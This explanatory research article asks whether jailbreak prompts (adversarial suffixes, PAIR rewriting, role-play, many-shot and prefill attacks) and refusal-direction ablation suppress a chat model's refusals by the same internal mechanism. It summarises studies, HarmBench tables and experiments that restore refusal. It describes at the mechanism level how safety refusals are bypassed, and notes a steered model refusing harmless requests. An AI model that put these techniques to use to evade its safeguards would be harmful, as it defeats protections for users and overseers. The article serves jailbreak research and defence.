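# Do jailbreak prompts and refusal-direction ablation work by the same internal mechanism?

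## What jailbreak prompts and refusal-direction ablation are

Chat models are language models that developers have trained to hold a conversation, follow instructions and decline harmful requests, such as a request for a blackmail letter. A jailbreak is a method of getting the model to comply anyway. Most jailbreaks use only a jailbreak prompt, which is a text input written so that the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Refusal-direction ablation requires access to the model itself. The attacker removes one direction, called the refusal direction, from the model's internal activations and then makes the harmful request in plain words.

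Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced this deletion, which they called directional ablation, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Jailbreak prompts and ablation both get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and several later papers assume that they do so by the same mechanism. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks from activations, says that one family of prompts has "the same mechanistic effect as directional ablation". *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) uses ablation during training as a stand-in for the worst-case jailbreak prompt, so that developers don't have to collect a large set of prompts. If the assumption holds, one simple internal edit can replace an endless list of prompts in testing and training. Otherwise, a model could pass a test based on ablation and still comply with a harmful request framed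 as role-play.

### The residual stream, causal attention and the chat template

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a running sum. It starts as a fixed encoding of the token. Each layer then reads the stream and adds the result of its computation. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

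Each layer has two parts. Write x(i, l) for the residual stream of token i at the start of layer l. The layer then computes

x̃(i, l) = x(i, l) + Attn(x(1, l), …, x(i, l))

x(i, l+1) = x̃(i, l) + MLP(x̃(i, l))

The attention part, Attn, moves information from one token to another. The second part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

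The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can store different information in it without interference. A direction is a vector of length one in that space. The projection of an activation onto a direction is their dot product, a single number that measures how strongly the activation expresses whatever the direction represents. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) points out that because all layers add to one shared stream, it makes sense to follow a single direction through the whole model even when the researcher found it at one layer.

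In the first formula, the attention part takes only tokens 1 to i. In this causal attention, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a mask adds minus infinity to the attention score of every later position, so the softmax function, which turns scores into weights, gives those positions a weight of zero. The model writes from left to right, so later tokens do not exist yet when it processes a given token. Text added later in a conversation, including a jailbreak prompt, therefore cannot change the activations at any earlier token. Serving software relies on this when it stores the attention keys and values of past tokens and reuses them for each new word.

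Software wraps the user's message in a chat template before the model receives it. The template typically consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the message, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Arditi and colleagues call the template tokens after the message the post-instruction tokens. These tokens are the same for every request, but each can attend to the entire request, and the model generates the first word of its answer at the last one.

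Refusal seems to depend on the post-instruction tokens, the part of the chat template that follows the request. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), every model tested refused fewer harmful requests when the researchers left these tokens out. The last word of the request can already attend to the whole request, so missing information does not explain the drop in refusals. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025) hypothesizes that safety decisions rely too heavily on information the model has gathered in this template region. Most measurements of the refusal direction are taken there.

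### Attacks through text

An input-space attack changes only the text that the model receives. The evidence covers six types.

- An adversarial suffix is a string, usually unreadable, that an optimisation algorithm such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) finds and the attacker places after the harmful request.
- In a rewriting attack such as PAIR, a second language model rewords the request until the target model answers it.
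- A role-play prompt casts the model as a character that has no rules, as in the human-written "Do Anything Now" templates.
- A persuasion prompt surrounds the request with reasons for granting it, such as a claim of professional need.
- A many-shot prompt puts a long series of sample exchanges in front of the request, and in each of them an assistant complies with a harmful demand.
- A prefill attack fixes the first words of the model's own answer, usually an expression of agreement, and lets the model continue from there.

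Causal attention limits which activations each type of jailbreak can change. A suffix comes after the request, so it leaves the activations on the request's tokens unchanged; the change begins at the suffix and carries through to the post-instruction tokens. A role-play script or a series of examples placed before the request can change the activations on everything that follows, including the request. A rewriting attack replaces the request's tokens. Prefill affects the fewest positions. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) notes that the activations over the whole prompt are bit-for-bit identical with and without the attack, because the model computes them before the first forced word appears.

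Directional ablation belongs to a different class, latent-space attacks, which change activations directly. None of the limits above apply to it, because it acts on every token at every layer and requires no change to the text.

### How Arditi and colleagues chose the refusal direction

The 2024 study covered 13 chat models with publicly available weights, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, in five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer and every post-instruction token. For token position i and layer l they then computed a difference in means,

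r(i, l) = μ(i, l) − ν(i, l)

where μ is the average activation over the harmful instructions and ν the average over the harmless ones. Averaging washes out the topic of any single request and leaves what separates the two groups as groups.

This gives one candidate vector for each combination of position and layer. To pick a single winner, Arditi and colleagues tried every candidate on 32 further instructions of each kind. They did not generate full answers for this. They added up the probability that the model gives to the tokens with which it usually opens a refusal, and took the log-odds, so that a value above zero means that a refusal is more likely than not. A candidate had to do three things:

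- push harmless instructions above zero, on average, when added to the activations;
- leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged when ablated (a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions, below 0.1);
- come from the first 80% of the layers, since a vector from the very end might only block the word with which refusals begin.

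Among the candidates that passed, the winner was the one whose ablation lowered the refusal log-odds on harmful instructions the most.

The best vector came from the last token of the template in nine of the 13 models, and from two or five tokens from the end in the other four. Its layer ranged from 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B to 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. The vectors passed the test of inducing refusal by very different margins, with a score of 7.68 for Llama-3 8B and only 0.13 for Llama-3 70B.

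This procedure uses no jailbreak prompts, so any match between the direction and what those prompts do inside the model is an empirical finding rather than a result of how the direction was defined. The averages compare harmful requests with harmless ones, rather than refused requests with answered ones. A well-behaved chat model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, so the formula can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a functional label and acknowledge that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

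### Ablation, worked by hand

Let u be the chosen vector scaled to length one. Directional ablation replaces each activation x by

x′ = x − (u · x) u

that is, it measures the projection of x onto u and subtracts exactly that much of u. Take a residual stream of three dimensions in place of several thousand, with x = (3, 1, 2) and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. The part of x that lies along u is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.56, 2.08, 0). Subtracting it leaves x′ = (1.44, −1.08, 2). The projection of the new vector is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, and the third number, which had no share in the direction, has not moved.

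Arditi and colleagues do this to both x and x̃ in every layer and at every token, including those the model generates in its answer, so the activations passed from one layer to the next have no component along u. They also show that a one-time edit of the weights, after which no part of the model can write along u, has the same effect.

Activation steering, which adds or subtracts a fixed vector, is less precise than ablation. In the example, subtracting 2.6u from every activation would give the same result for x, but an activation with no refusal component would end up at −2.6, a value the model may never produce on its own. In experiments, subtraction removed refusal about as well as ablation did, but in Llama-3 8B it raised the loss (the prediction error) on the model's own harmless answers from 0.195 to 0.441, while ablation raised it to 0.213.

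### What ablation did to the 13 models

The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, none of which had been used to find the direction. Arditi and colleagues scored each answer twice, checking it for stock refusal phrases and using a separate model, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether the content was safe. Without intervention, the models refused nearly every request. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe answers in all five model families. For Llama-3 8B, the share of answers with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 judged safe fell from 97% to 15%.

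The gap between 1% and 15% is a reason to score answers carefully, because some contain neither a refusal nor harmful content. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an ablated Llama-3 70B generated an explanation that it is round.

In the reverse experiment, Arditi and colleagues gave the models 100 harmless instructions and added the vector r only at its own layer. The models began to refuse the instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Based on both results, Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. That is fair for plain requests, but the results don't show whether it holds for disguised ones.

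The edit left the model's other abilities largely intact. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 79.9 before the edit. However, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points for all 13 models. That test includes questions on conspiracies and stereotypes, which are similar to the topics models refuse to discuss. An ablated Llama-3 8B could still recite a standard refusal sentence when the user asked for it, so the edit does more than block certain words.

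Base models give further reason to suspect that the direction has to do with harm as well as refusal. Arditi and colleagues examined the base versions of four models, before any training to follow instructions or refuse. Base models do not refuse harmful requests, yet the direction was strongly active on harmful instructions and weakly active on harmless ones, much as in the chat versions. Safety training seems to have attached refusal to a representation that already existed.

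Later work has repeated the basic effect. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) estimated the direction from 256 instructions of each kind. Ablation at each model's best layer and position doubled vulnerability to plain harmful requests in all twelve models tested.

### The comparison with prompt attacks on HarmBench

Arditi and colleagues also compared the weight-edit form of ablation with prompt attacks on the HarmBench benchmark, using 159 harmful requests. The attack success rate is the percentage of answers that HarmBench's classifier labeled as successes. HarmBench's rules require each model's default system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of the conversation. The paper also reports a success rate without that prompt, but only for ablation.

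| Model | Ablation, with system prompt | Ablation, without | Suffix tuned to each request (GCG) | Rewriting (PAIR) | "Do Anything Now" templates | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 | 58.0 | 28.4 | 7.0 |
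| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 | 51.5 | 31.5 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 | – | 54.5 | 42.2 | 8.5 |

Ablation makes the same edit for every request. On Qwen, it works about as well as suffixes that an algorithm tuned separately for each request, and better than the other jailbreak prompts.

Ablated Llama-2 7B gave a harmful answer to 79.9% of the requests without its system prompt and to 22.6% with it. Llama-2 seems to respond more strongly than Qwen to system prompts in general. Arditi and colleagues tried twelve different system prompts on both ablated 7B models. Llama-2 gave harmful answers to an average of 30.0% of requests, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and Qwen to 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The Llama-2 system prompt contains safety rules, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant, but this difference in wording had little effect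 on Qwen. Replacing Qwen's prompt with the Llama-2 one lowered the rate of harmful answers from 79.2% to 75.5% for the ablated 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% for the 14B.

A model with the refusal component removed from all its activations can still withhold most harmful answers if its prompt contains safety instructions. Some of this behavior must therefore depend on something other than that component, and later studies have found more than one direction that affects refusal.

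The GCG results support the same conclusion. With the system prompt in place, tuned suffixes beat ablation on all three Llama-2 models, by 36.0% to 4.4% on the largest. A suffix that only lowered the refusal component should not outperform removing that component completely. The gap could have other causes, since GCG has the advantage of searching afresh for every request, and the estimated direction may be slightly off. Arditi and colleagues say their extraction method is probably not optimal and regard their paper as an existence proof. Still, the results for these three models under these conditions are hard to reconcile with the idea in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that ablation reproduces the worst case of a jailbreak.

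In the table, Llama-2 is less vulnerable than Qwen to both prompt attacks and ablation, but six models from two families are too few to show that the two weaknesses go together. Llama-2's low ablation figures also depend on the system prompt, and the paper has no prompt-attack figures without the system prompt.

### Three meanings of "the same mechanism"

People who disagree about whether jailbreak prompts and refusal-direction ablation share a mechanism often mean different things by "same mechanism". The phrase can refer to the model's behaviour, to one internal variable, or to its whole internal state.

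Two attacks share a mechanism in the behavioural sense if both make the model answer requests it would otherwise have refused. The HarmBench comparison is evidence only for a shared mechanism in this sense. Both methods should have success rates above the no-attack baseline, even if they have nothing in common inside the model.

Most of the literature means that the two methods act on a shared variable, so that a jailbreak prompt lowers the refusal component and this makes the model comply. If that is right, the projection onto the refusal direction should fall when a jailbreak succeeds, and it should fall further than it does under harmless changes to the text, such as adding a random suffix of equal length. This fall alone would not establish the causal part of the claim, because it could accompany compliance without causing it. Restoring the component while the jailbreak is running should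 also bring refusal back, while adding a random vector of the same size should not. If the model has already been ablated, a jailbreak prompt should increase compliance only slightly. The statement in *Revisiting JBShield* is a shared-variable claim based on the suffix analysis in the 2024 paper, which found a fall in the projection for one suffix in one small model.

Jailbreak prompts and ablation could both reduce the refusal component but act at different points. A prompt might lower the component directly, or it might disguise the request so well that the model no longer represents it as harmful, so nothing triggers refusal. Researchers distinguish these cases with a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful rather than whether it will refuse. *HARC* (2026) reports that three attacks affected the two directions differently while the model read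 the prompt. "Do Anything Now" lowered refusal and left harmfulness intact. PAIR drove harmfulness negative while the refusal direction was active. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, suppressed both to levels close to those of benign prompts. If that pattern is general, the claim that jailbreaks and ablation act on the same variable could be true for some attack types but not others, so the question needs a narrower category than "jailbreaks".

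Having the same whole internal state is a much stronger condition than having the same refusal projection. In the three-dimensional example, ablation turned (3, 1, 2) into (1.44, −1.08, 2). A prompt that led to (4, −3, 7) would also give a refusal projection of zero, since 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, but the rest of the state would be different. If the whole states were the same, no detector with access to all the activations could distinguish an ablated model from one under a jailbreak prompt. A model trained to stay safe under ablation would also stay safe under jailbreak prompts. And every state that ablation creates would be reachable, meaning that some text input produces it in the unmodified model.

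Not every jailbreak attack can produce exactly the same internal state as ablation. Ablation sets the refusal component to exactly zero at every token and every layer, but a prefill attack leaves all activations over the prompt unchanged, including their refusal component. It remains open whether the states that prompts produce are close enough to the ablated state for training or testing on one to carry over to the other.

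None of the three meanings guarantees that a model's weakness to ablation predicts its weakness to prompts. Ablation removes the refusal component directly, so it measures how the model behaves without it. A prompt has to reduce the component through the model's own processing of text, and two models that behave identically after ablation may differ greatly in how easily a prompt can do that.

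## Measurements of the refusal direction during jailbreaks

To check whether a jailbreak reduces the refusal component, researchers run a harmful request with and without the jailbreak, record the activations near the end of the prompt, and compare their components along the refusal direction. This requires no intervention in the model. The evidence for a reduction is most consistent for adversarial suffixes and weaker for other kinds of jailbreak prompt.

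### One suffix on Qwen 1.8B

Arditi and colleagues studied a single adversarial suffix that works against Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their 13 models. They collected 128 harmful requests that the model refuses and ran each one three times: alone, with the adversarial suffix, and, as a control, with a newly drawn random suffix of the same length. They also ran 128 harmless requests for comparison.

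The measurement was the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token of the prompt and the refusal direction, which is the projection divided by the length of the activation and lies between −1 and 1. It was high for harmful requests and stayed high when random suffixes were added. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless requests.

A cosine can also fall because the activation has grown longer while its refusal component stayed the same. Arditi and colleagues' second measurement makes this explanation less likely, since it used projections, which aren't divided by the activation's length. Each layer's attention consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream. Projecting a head's output onto the refusal direction measures how much that head contributes to the refusal component. The researchers picked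 the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. The adversarial suffix sharply reduced their contributions, while random suffixes did not.

These heads normally draw on the tokens of the harmful request. When the adversarial suffix is added, their attention shifts from the request to the suffix. The activations on the request stay the same, so any sign of harm there remains, but the suffix seems to keep that information from reaching the template tokens. Ablation removes the refusal component from the request's tokens as well as from the last token. In this case, the suffix and ablation both leave little refusal component at the last token, but the activations earlier in the prompt differ.

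Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one suffix on one model, and they do not claim to fully explain how suffixes work. They also note that their findings conflict with an earlier study by Zou and colleagues, who found that adversarial suffixes barely changed the model's representation of harmfulness.

### The attention shift in other suffixes and models

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) later repeated the attention finding on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. On Gemma2 2B, they combined 1,200 GCG suffixes with 741 harmful instructions to make nearly 900,000 prompts, many of which failed as attacks. They repeated the main checks on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama-3.1 8B, using 100 suffixes for each model.

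To find which route through the model the attack depends on, they first blocked the template tokens from attending to the suffix in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, and almost every attack failed. Blocking the suffix's other routes only occasionally made an attack fail. They then used 300 pairs, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same instruction, and copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

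To measure how far a suffix takes over the template tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. Let y be the total attention output at the last template token in some layer, and y(T) the part of it that comes from a group of tokens T. The score is

D(T) = (y(T) · y) / (y · y)

and the scores of all tokens add up to 1. For GCG suffixes, the score was more than 1.5 times as high as for other kinds of added text, including a hand-written instruction to comply. In some layers the suffix accounted for nearly all of the attention output, and the harmful instruction for almost none.

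Suffixes with higher scores also worked on more instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes in the layer where the relationship was strongest. The relationship held when the researchers computed the scores only from prompts that the model had refused, so a suffix can take over much of the attention without producing a jailbreak.

These experiments identify the attention pathway through which the suffix acts, but not what information that pathway carries. The dominance score covers the whole attention output, and Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open how it relates to the refusal direction. A suffix that crowds out the request would reduce the refusal component, but also everything else the template tokens normally take from the request.

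*Attention Slipping* (2025) found a similar shift for other attacks. It tested GCG, many-shot prompts and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, on 100 harmful requests and four models. Part of each attack was masked, then restored step by step. As the attack success rate rose, the share of attention on the harmful request fell. However, the paper measured attention across all heads rather than in the heads that contribute to refusal. The long series of examples in a many-shot prompt is likely to draw attention away from the request whether or not the examples affect refusal.

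### The average shift caused by four attacks

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) make the broadest claim for a shared mechanism. They call ablation of the refusal direction "a general mechanism" that various types of attack use. They tested Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, using four attacks: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a fixed set of human-written templates.

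For each attack and model, Yu and colleagues kept only the requests on which the attack succeeded. They computed the average activation over the attacked versions and subtracted the average over the original requests:

s(l) = mean of h(l, A(x)) − mean of h(l, x)

Here x is the original request, A(x) is its attacked version, h(l, ·) is the activation at layer l on the last token of the user's turn, and s(l) is the average shift that the attack causes. The researchers also computed a refusal direction r(l) for each layer from a separate set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions, by subtracting the mean harmless activation from the mean harmful one. Since r(l) points from harmless to harmful, an attack that suppresses refusal should move activations towards −r(l). They therefore measured the cosine similarity between s(l) and −r(l).

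The paper describes the average cosines for all four attacks as "significantly higher than chance". It plots the values across layers but doesn't give numbers in the text. The chance level came from a direction made by splitting the same instructions into two random groups and subtracting one group's average from the other's.

This baseline controls for the choice of direction but not for the change of text. Arditi and colleagues compared their suffix with random suffixes, but Yu and colleagues did not compare their attacks with harmless rewrites or ineffective role-play scripts. Any longer or differently worded prompt may cause some of the shift towards the harmless side. The selection also doesn't exclude requests that the model would have answered without an attack. In the paper's later tests, Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 41.1% of requests with no attack.

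### How much of the shift a cosine accounts for

Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B have residual streams of 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which here is 1/64, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.4 between an attack's shift and the reversed refusal direction would be about 25 times the chance level, too high to plausibly be a coincidence.

The same cosine means that most of the shift is perpendicular to the refusal direction. The part along the refusal direction accounts for 0.4² = 16% of the shift's squared length, and the other 84% lies in directions that ablation doesn't change. If the shift has a length of 10, it moves the activation 4 units against the refusal direction and √84, or about 9.2 units, perpendicular to it.

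The share of the shift that lies along the refusal direction is likely to be even smaller for a single prompt. Averaging over many requests cancels movements that differ between requests, which shortens the average shift but doesn't change the average movement along the refusal direction. The cosine between the average shift and the refusal direction therefore tends to be higher than the typical cosine for individual requests.

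The 16% is the refusal direction's share of the squared length of the activation change, which measures how far the activation moved. The refusal direction's share of the attack's effect on the answer may be different. The remaining 84% could reflect a role-play's setting or writing style and have no influence on whether the model complies, or it could include a second mechanism that makes the model comply. The cosine can't distinguish these possibilities.

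It also doesn't measure distance. A shift can point exactly against the refusal direction and still be too short to bring the component down to the level typical of harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues' ablation sets the component to zero, but that level is not always zero. In Llama-3 8B, Yu and colleagues found that harmless prompts have refusal components well away from zero, and that zeroing the component made the model perform worse in early tests. Their version of ablation resets it to the average for harmless prompts. A jailbreak prompt that made a harmful request look completely harmless to this model should bring the component near that average, so it would not reproduce the original form of ablation.

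Yu and colleagues also plot the activations of Llama-3 8B in two dimensions, where the attack shifts appear closely aligned with the reversed refusal direction. They chose the two dimensions that capture the most variation among plain harmful and harmless instructions. The plot leaves out any part of an attack's shift outside that plane, so the shifts can look much better aligned than they are in the full space.

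### Refusal and affirmation heads

An average shift could also hide different effects in different parts of the model. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked at individual attention heads in five Llama and Vicuna models under seven attacks. They measured how much each head's output favoured a refusal word over an agreement word as the next token ("Sorry" over "Sure" for Llama-2 7B), rather than projecting the output onto the refusal direction.

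In each model, the researchers picked the refusal head that contributed most to refusing harmful requests and the affirmation head that contributed most to agreeing to harmless ones. They scaled the measurements so that 1 is the refusal head's normal value on plain harmful requests and the affirmation head's normal value on harmless requests. The table gives the average scaled values for two of the models. GPTFuzz automatically alters human-written templates, DeepInception uses nested fiction, ReNeLLM places a reworded request inside a task such as completing a table, and CodeChameleon disguises the request as a coding problem.

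| Prompt | Llama-2 7B, refusal head | Llama-2 7B, affirmation head | Vicuna 7B, refusal head | Vicuna 7B, affirmation head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
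| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

He et al. conclude that all seven attacks suppress the refusal signal and strengthen the affirmation signal. Their measurements support the claim about affirmation much better than the claim about refusal. On Llama-2 7B, GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at 0.9997 of its normal value while raising the affirmation head almost to its level on harmless requests. Across all five models, the refusal head stayed within 5% of its normal value in eight of the 35 combinations of model and attack. On Llama-2 7B, GPTFuzz instead suppressed the refusal head and barely moved the affirmation head.

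The GCG result may be compatible with the finding by Arditi et al. that a suffix suppressed the heads that contribute most to refusal, although the two appear to conflict. The studies used different models, and one head can stay active while others are suppressed. He et al. also measured only a head's direct effect on two output words, which can differ from its effect on the refusal direction. Still, an attack that adds a push towards agreement and leaves part of the refusal signal in place does something that ablation does not.

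Their summary statistic obscures this difference. They report correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between how safe a classifier trained on the model's activations rates a prompt and a combined score for the two heads. This score adds the rise in affirmation to the fall in refusal. For GCG on Llama-2 7B, almost all of the change in the score comes from the affirmation head, but it affects the correlation in the same way as a drop in refusal would.

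The refusal signal also depends on when it is measured. He et al. tracked it in Llama-2 7B during the answer to one AutoDAN prompt. The model began with a refusal while the signal was strong, then complied as it faded. In *HARC*, by contrast, refusal and harmfulness were strongly active while the model was already writing harmful answers to successful "Do Anything Now" and PAIR prompts. The paper's explanation is that this activity comes too late to change the answer. A jailbreak can therefore succeed even if the refusal component is high during the answer. Most studies measure only the end of the prompt.

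### Comparing successful and failed attacks

A further problem is that Yu and colleagues kept only successful attacks, so their measurements cannot show whether the refusal component falls further when an attack succeeds than when it fails. Suppose an attack works on 100 of 400 requests and the component falls in all 100. If it fell just as far in the other 300, the attack suppresses refusal in general, and something else determines whether the model complies.

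Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made the missing comparison for GCG. For each of four models, they generated 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and tried each suffix on the 99 requests GCG had not tuned it for. The resulting 990,000 combinations per model included both successes and failures.

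For each combination, they measured the refusal component of the request before any suffix, along with two effects of adding the suffix. The push is the drop in the refusal component, and the orthogonal shift is the length of the movement at right angles to the refusal direction. They then used logistic regression to estimate how well the three quantities together predict success, accounting for requests that are easy to jailbreak and suffixes that are generally strong.

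| Model | Push away from refusal | Orthogonal shift | Refusal component before the suffix | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.05 | 0.29 | −1.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna 13B | 3.45 | −0.78 | −4.85 | 50% |
| Llama-2 7B | 3.61 | −0.28 | −1.38 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.06 | 0.53 | −0.18 (not significant) | 19% |

The first three columns of numbers give the change in the log-odds of success when a quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their average. For Llama-2 7B, 3.61 means the odds increase about 37-fold, and for Llama-3.2 1B, 1.06 means they nearly triple. Suppression separates successful suffixes from failed ones, and it is the strongest predictor in three of the four models. In Vicuna, the refusal component of the original request is a stronger predictor, perhaps partly because the regression includes some requests that Vicuna answers without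 any suffix.

On its own, the orthogonal shift predicts success fairly well in three models. Adding the push to the regression shrinks the orthogonal shift's effect in all three, from 2.54 to slightly below zero in Llama-2 7B. Suffixes that produce a large orthogonal shift probably tend to produce a large push too, and most of the predictive value comes from the push. For GCG suffixes, the part of the shift outside the refusal direction therefore seems to matter less, even though it may account for most of the shift's squared length.

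This is the best observational evidence that a jailbreak prompt works through the refusal direction, but it is still correlational. To go beyond correlation, Ball and colleagues changed the suffix search on Llama-3.2 1B to favour a larger push. The success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best of six settings, but two settings lowered it. A small effect is unsurprising because the push explains only a modest part of the variation in that model.

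The relationship also may not extend beyond suffixes. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) compared different types of jailbreak and found that most of the effective ones substantially reduced how harmful the request appeared in the model's activations. But the size of the reduction was not clearly related to the attack success rate, and the reductions were less pronounced in one model, MPT 7B. The paper suggests that a model may sometimes comply even when perceived harmfulness stays relatively high, because its training to follow instructions outweighs the perceived harm. A larger drop can therefore identify the stronger of two GCG suffixes without showing whether a suffix is more effective than a role-play prompt.

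## Experiments that restore refusal during a jailbreak

To test whether a fall in the refusal component causes a jailbreak to succeed, researchers run a successful jailbreak prompt, restore the component to its normal level for harmful requests, and check whether the model refuses again. In published experiments it usually does, but this alone doesn't show how the jailbreak worked.

### Resetting the refusal component

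Yu and colleagues ran this experiment on the same three models and four attacks they used to measure the average shift. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect the attack prompts that succeeded against the model.
2. Run the original harmful requests without the attack and average their refusal components at each layer.
3. Run the attack prompts again, replacing the refusal component at each layer with that average.
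4. Let the model answer, and score the answers with HarmBench's classifier.

If u is the refusal direction scaled to length one and m(l) is the average projection of the original requests at layer l, the third step is

h′(l, A(x)) = h(l, A(x)) − (u · h(l, A(x))) u + m(l) u

The first two terms are ordinary ablation, and the last one adds back the normal amount of refusal. In the earlier example, u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose plain harmful requests have an average projection of 2.6, and an attack moves the activation to (1, 0.5, 4), where the projection is only 1.0. Restoration adds 1.6u and gives (1.96, 1.78, 4), which has a projection of 2.6 again. The third number stays at 4, so the attack's other changes to the activation remain.

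Yu and colleagues report that restoring refusal "effectively disables all attacks". They plot the change in attack success rate for each model and attack but don't give the values, so the size of the drop is hard to compare across attacks.

Some of these results probably rest on very few prompts. In the paper's main evaluation of 400 requests, AutoDAN got harmful answers from the original Llama-3 8B 2.07% of the time (about eight requests), while the same model gave harmful answers to 10.4% of requests with no attack. The human-written templates also got fewer harmful answers than no attack on Llama-3 8B, as did both methods on Gemma 7B. If the model would have answered a request without the attack, resetting the component to the group's average could create a refusal rather than restore one.

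The paper also doesn't report a control with a random direction, so it's hard to rule out that a change of the same size in another direction would have disrupted some of the attacks.

The result for PAIR is surprising because *HARC* found that PAIR suppressed harmfulness and left the refusal direction active. If the refusal component is already near its normal level, restoring it should change little. The two papers may use similar names for different things. Yu and colleagues' direction separates harmful from harmless requests, so it may include much of what *HARC* calls harmfulness.

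### Jailbreak vectors that work across attack types

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery restored refusal with vectors they had extracted from jailbreaks. They started with 26 jailbreak types and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well enough on a model, they ran 282 requests with and without the jailbreak and took the activations in a middle layer at the last token of the instruction. They subtracted each request's activation without the jailbreak from its activation with it, then averaged the differences to get a jailbreak vector for that type.

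They then took up to 20 successful prompts of each jailbreak type, excluding any used to build that type's vector, and subtracted one jailbreak vector at a time from the activations at every token. If two jailbreak types work in unrelated ways, subtracting the vector for one shouldn't stop the other from working. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length.

The table gives the percentage of these prompts that still succeeded, averaged over the vectors for each model. Without intervention, the figure would be 100%.

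| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without its harmfulness part | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.5 | 18.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

(For Llama-3 8B without the harmfulness part, the paper's summary prints 35.4, the same value as for Llama-3.2 3B. The detailed results for its two vectors are 37.5 and 0, which average 18.8.)

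A vector built from one type of jailbreak often stops other types too. On Vicuna 13B, the vector built from unreadable GCG suffixes stopped every successful prompt of all 13 types, including role-play scripts. The weakest vector on that model, built from prompts that ask for a Wikipedia article, stopped 87% of them. The Llama results are less certain because they are based on only 37 to 50 prompts per model and two or three jailbreak types.

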